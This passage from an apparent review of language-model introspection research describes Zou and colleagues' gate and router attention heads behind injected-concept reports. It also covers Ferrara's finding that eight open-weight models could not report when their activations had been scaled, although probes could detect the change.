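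In the other control, they replaced one of the ten words with the name of the concept and injected nothing. The models rarely picked that position, so the word alone is not enough to make them choose it. But the words in the list were already unrelated, so one more unrelated word hardly stands out. A text that drew the model's attention to one position, like the gaslight prompt, would be a harder test.

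### Is this metacognition?

Zou and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer. They examined attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and found two groups:

- Gate heads, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports any position. The researchers selected 32 in each model, about 3% to 4% of its heads.
- Router heads, in a later layer, influence which position the model reports. Each model has only one or two.

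The researchers tested the division between gate heads and router heads by copying the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the researchers instead reset the gate heads to their values without an injection, the models reported a position far less often, even when the router heads still supplied one.

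Zou and colleagues argue that one process supplies the position and another regulates whether the model reports it, so the model does more than translate a disturbance directly into words. They see this as indirect support for functional metacognition, in which a system processes information about its own state and uses it to control its reports.

The argument works well against a simple reflex, but it does not settle the stricter question of whether anything in the model represents its state as altered. A two-part mechanism could regulate a report without such a representation, just as the threshold rule Singh and colleagues describe could detect steering without one.

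### Models that noticed nothing

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary test questions, for instance by scaling the activations up or down. He then asked each model whether its computation had changed. None answered better than chance.

The most precise result comes from Ferrara's 11,216 pairs of trials, each with one altered and one unaltered trial, on two models of about 7 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test put the true value within 0.0015 of chance. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. Giving the same answer every time produces an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the narrow margin partly reflects these uniform replies.

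The untrained models failed even though their activations contained a signal to report. Probes distinguished altered from unaltered trials with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara trained to report alterations classified all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 without an alteration.

Ferrara's results do not contradict the positive ones as directly as they seem to. He scaled activations during a test question, whereas the positive studies added a vector for a concept, and mostly used larger models or searched for the most detectable concepts. He also required replies in a fixed data format. This may have contributed to his result, since Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in the smaller of their two models. The format does not make correct reports impossible, however, because the trained model was able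 to give them.

Ferrara's design includes two controls that could help explain a successful detection. One uses random alterations that disrupt the output as much as the planted state does, and the other asks an unaltered copy of the model to judge from the visible text. He matched the disruption for only one model, and used the weakest of the three kinds of observer he had planned. These gaps matter little because he found no successful detection to explain. For the same reason, his study cannot show whether the detections in larger models come from general sensitivity to anomalies.

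Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer whether or not Ferrara had altered its activations, but it was less confident in that answer when they had been altered. Its confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. The alteration may have lowered the model's confidence directly, without any part of the model detecting the change.
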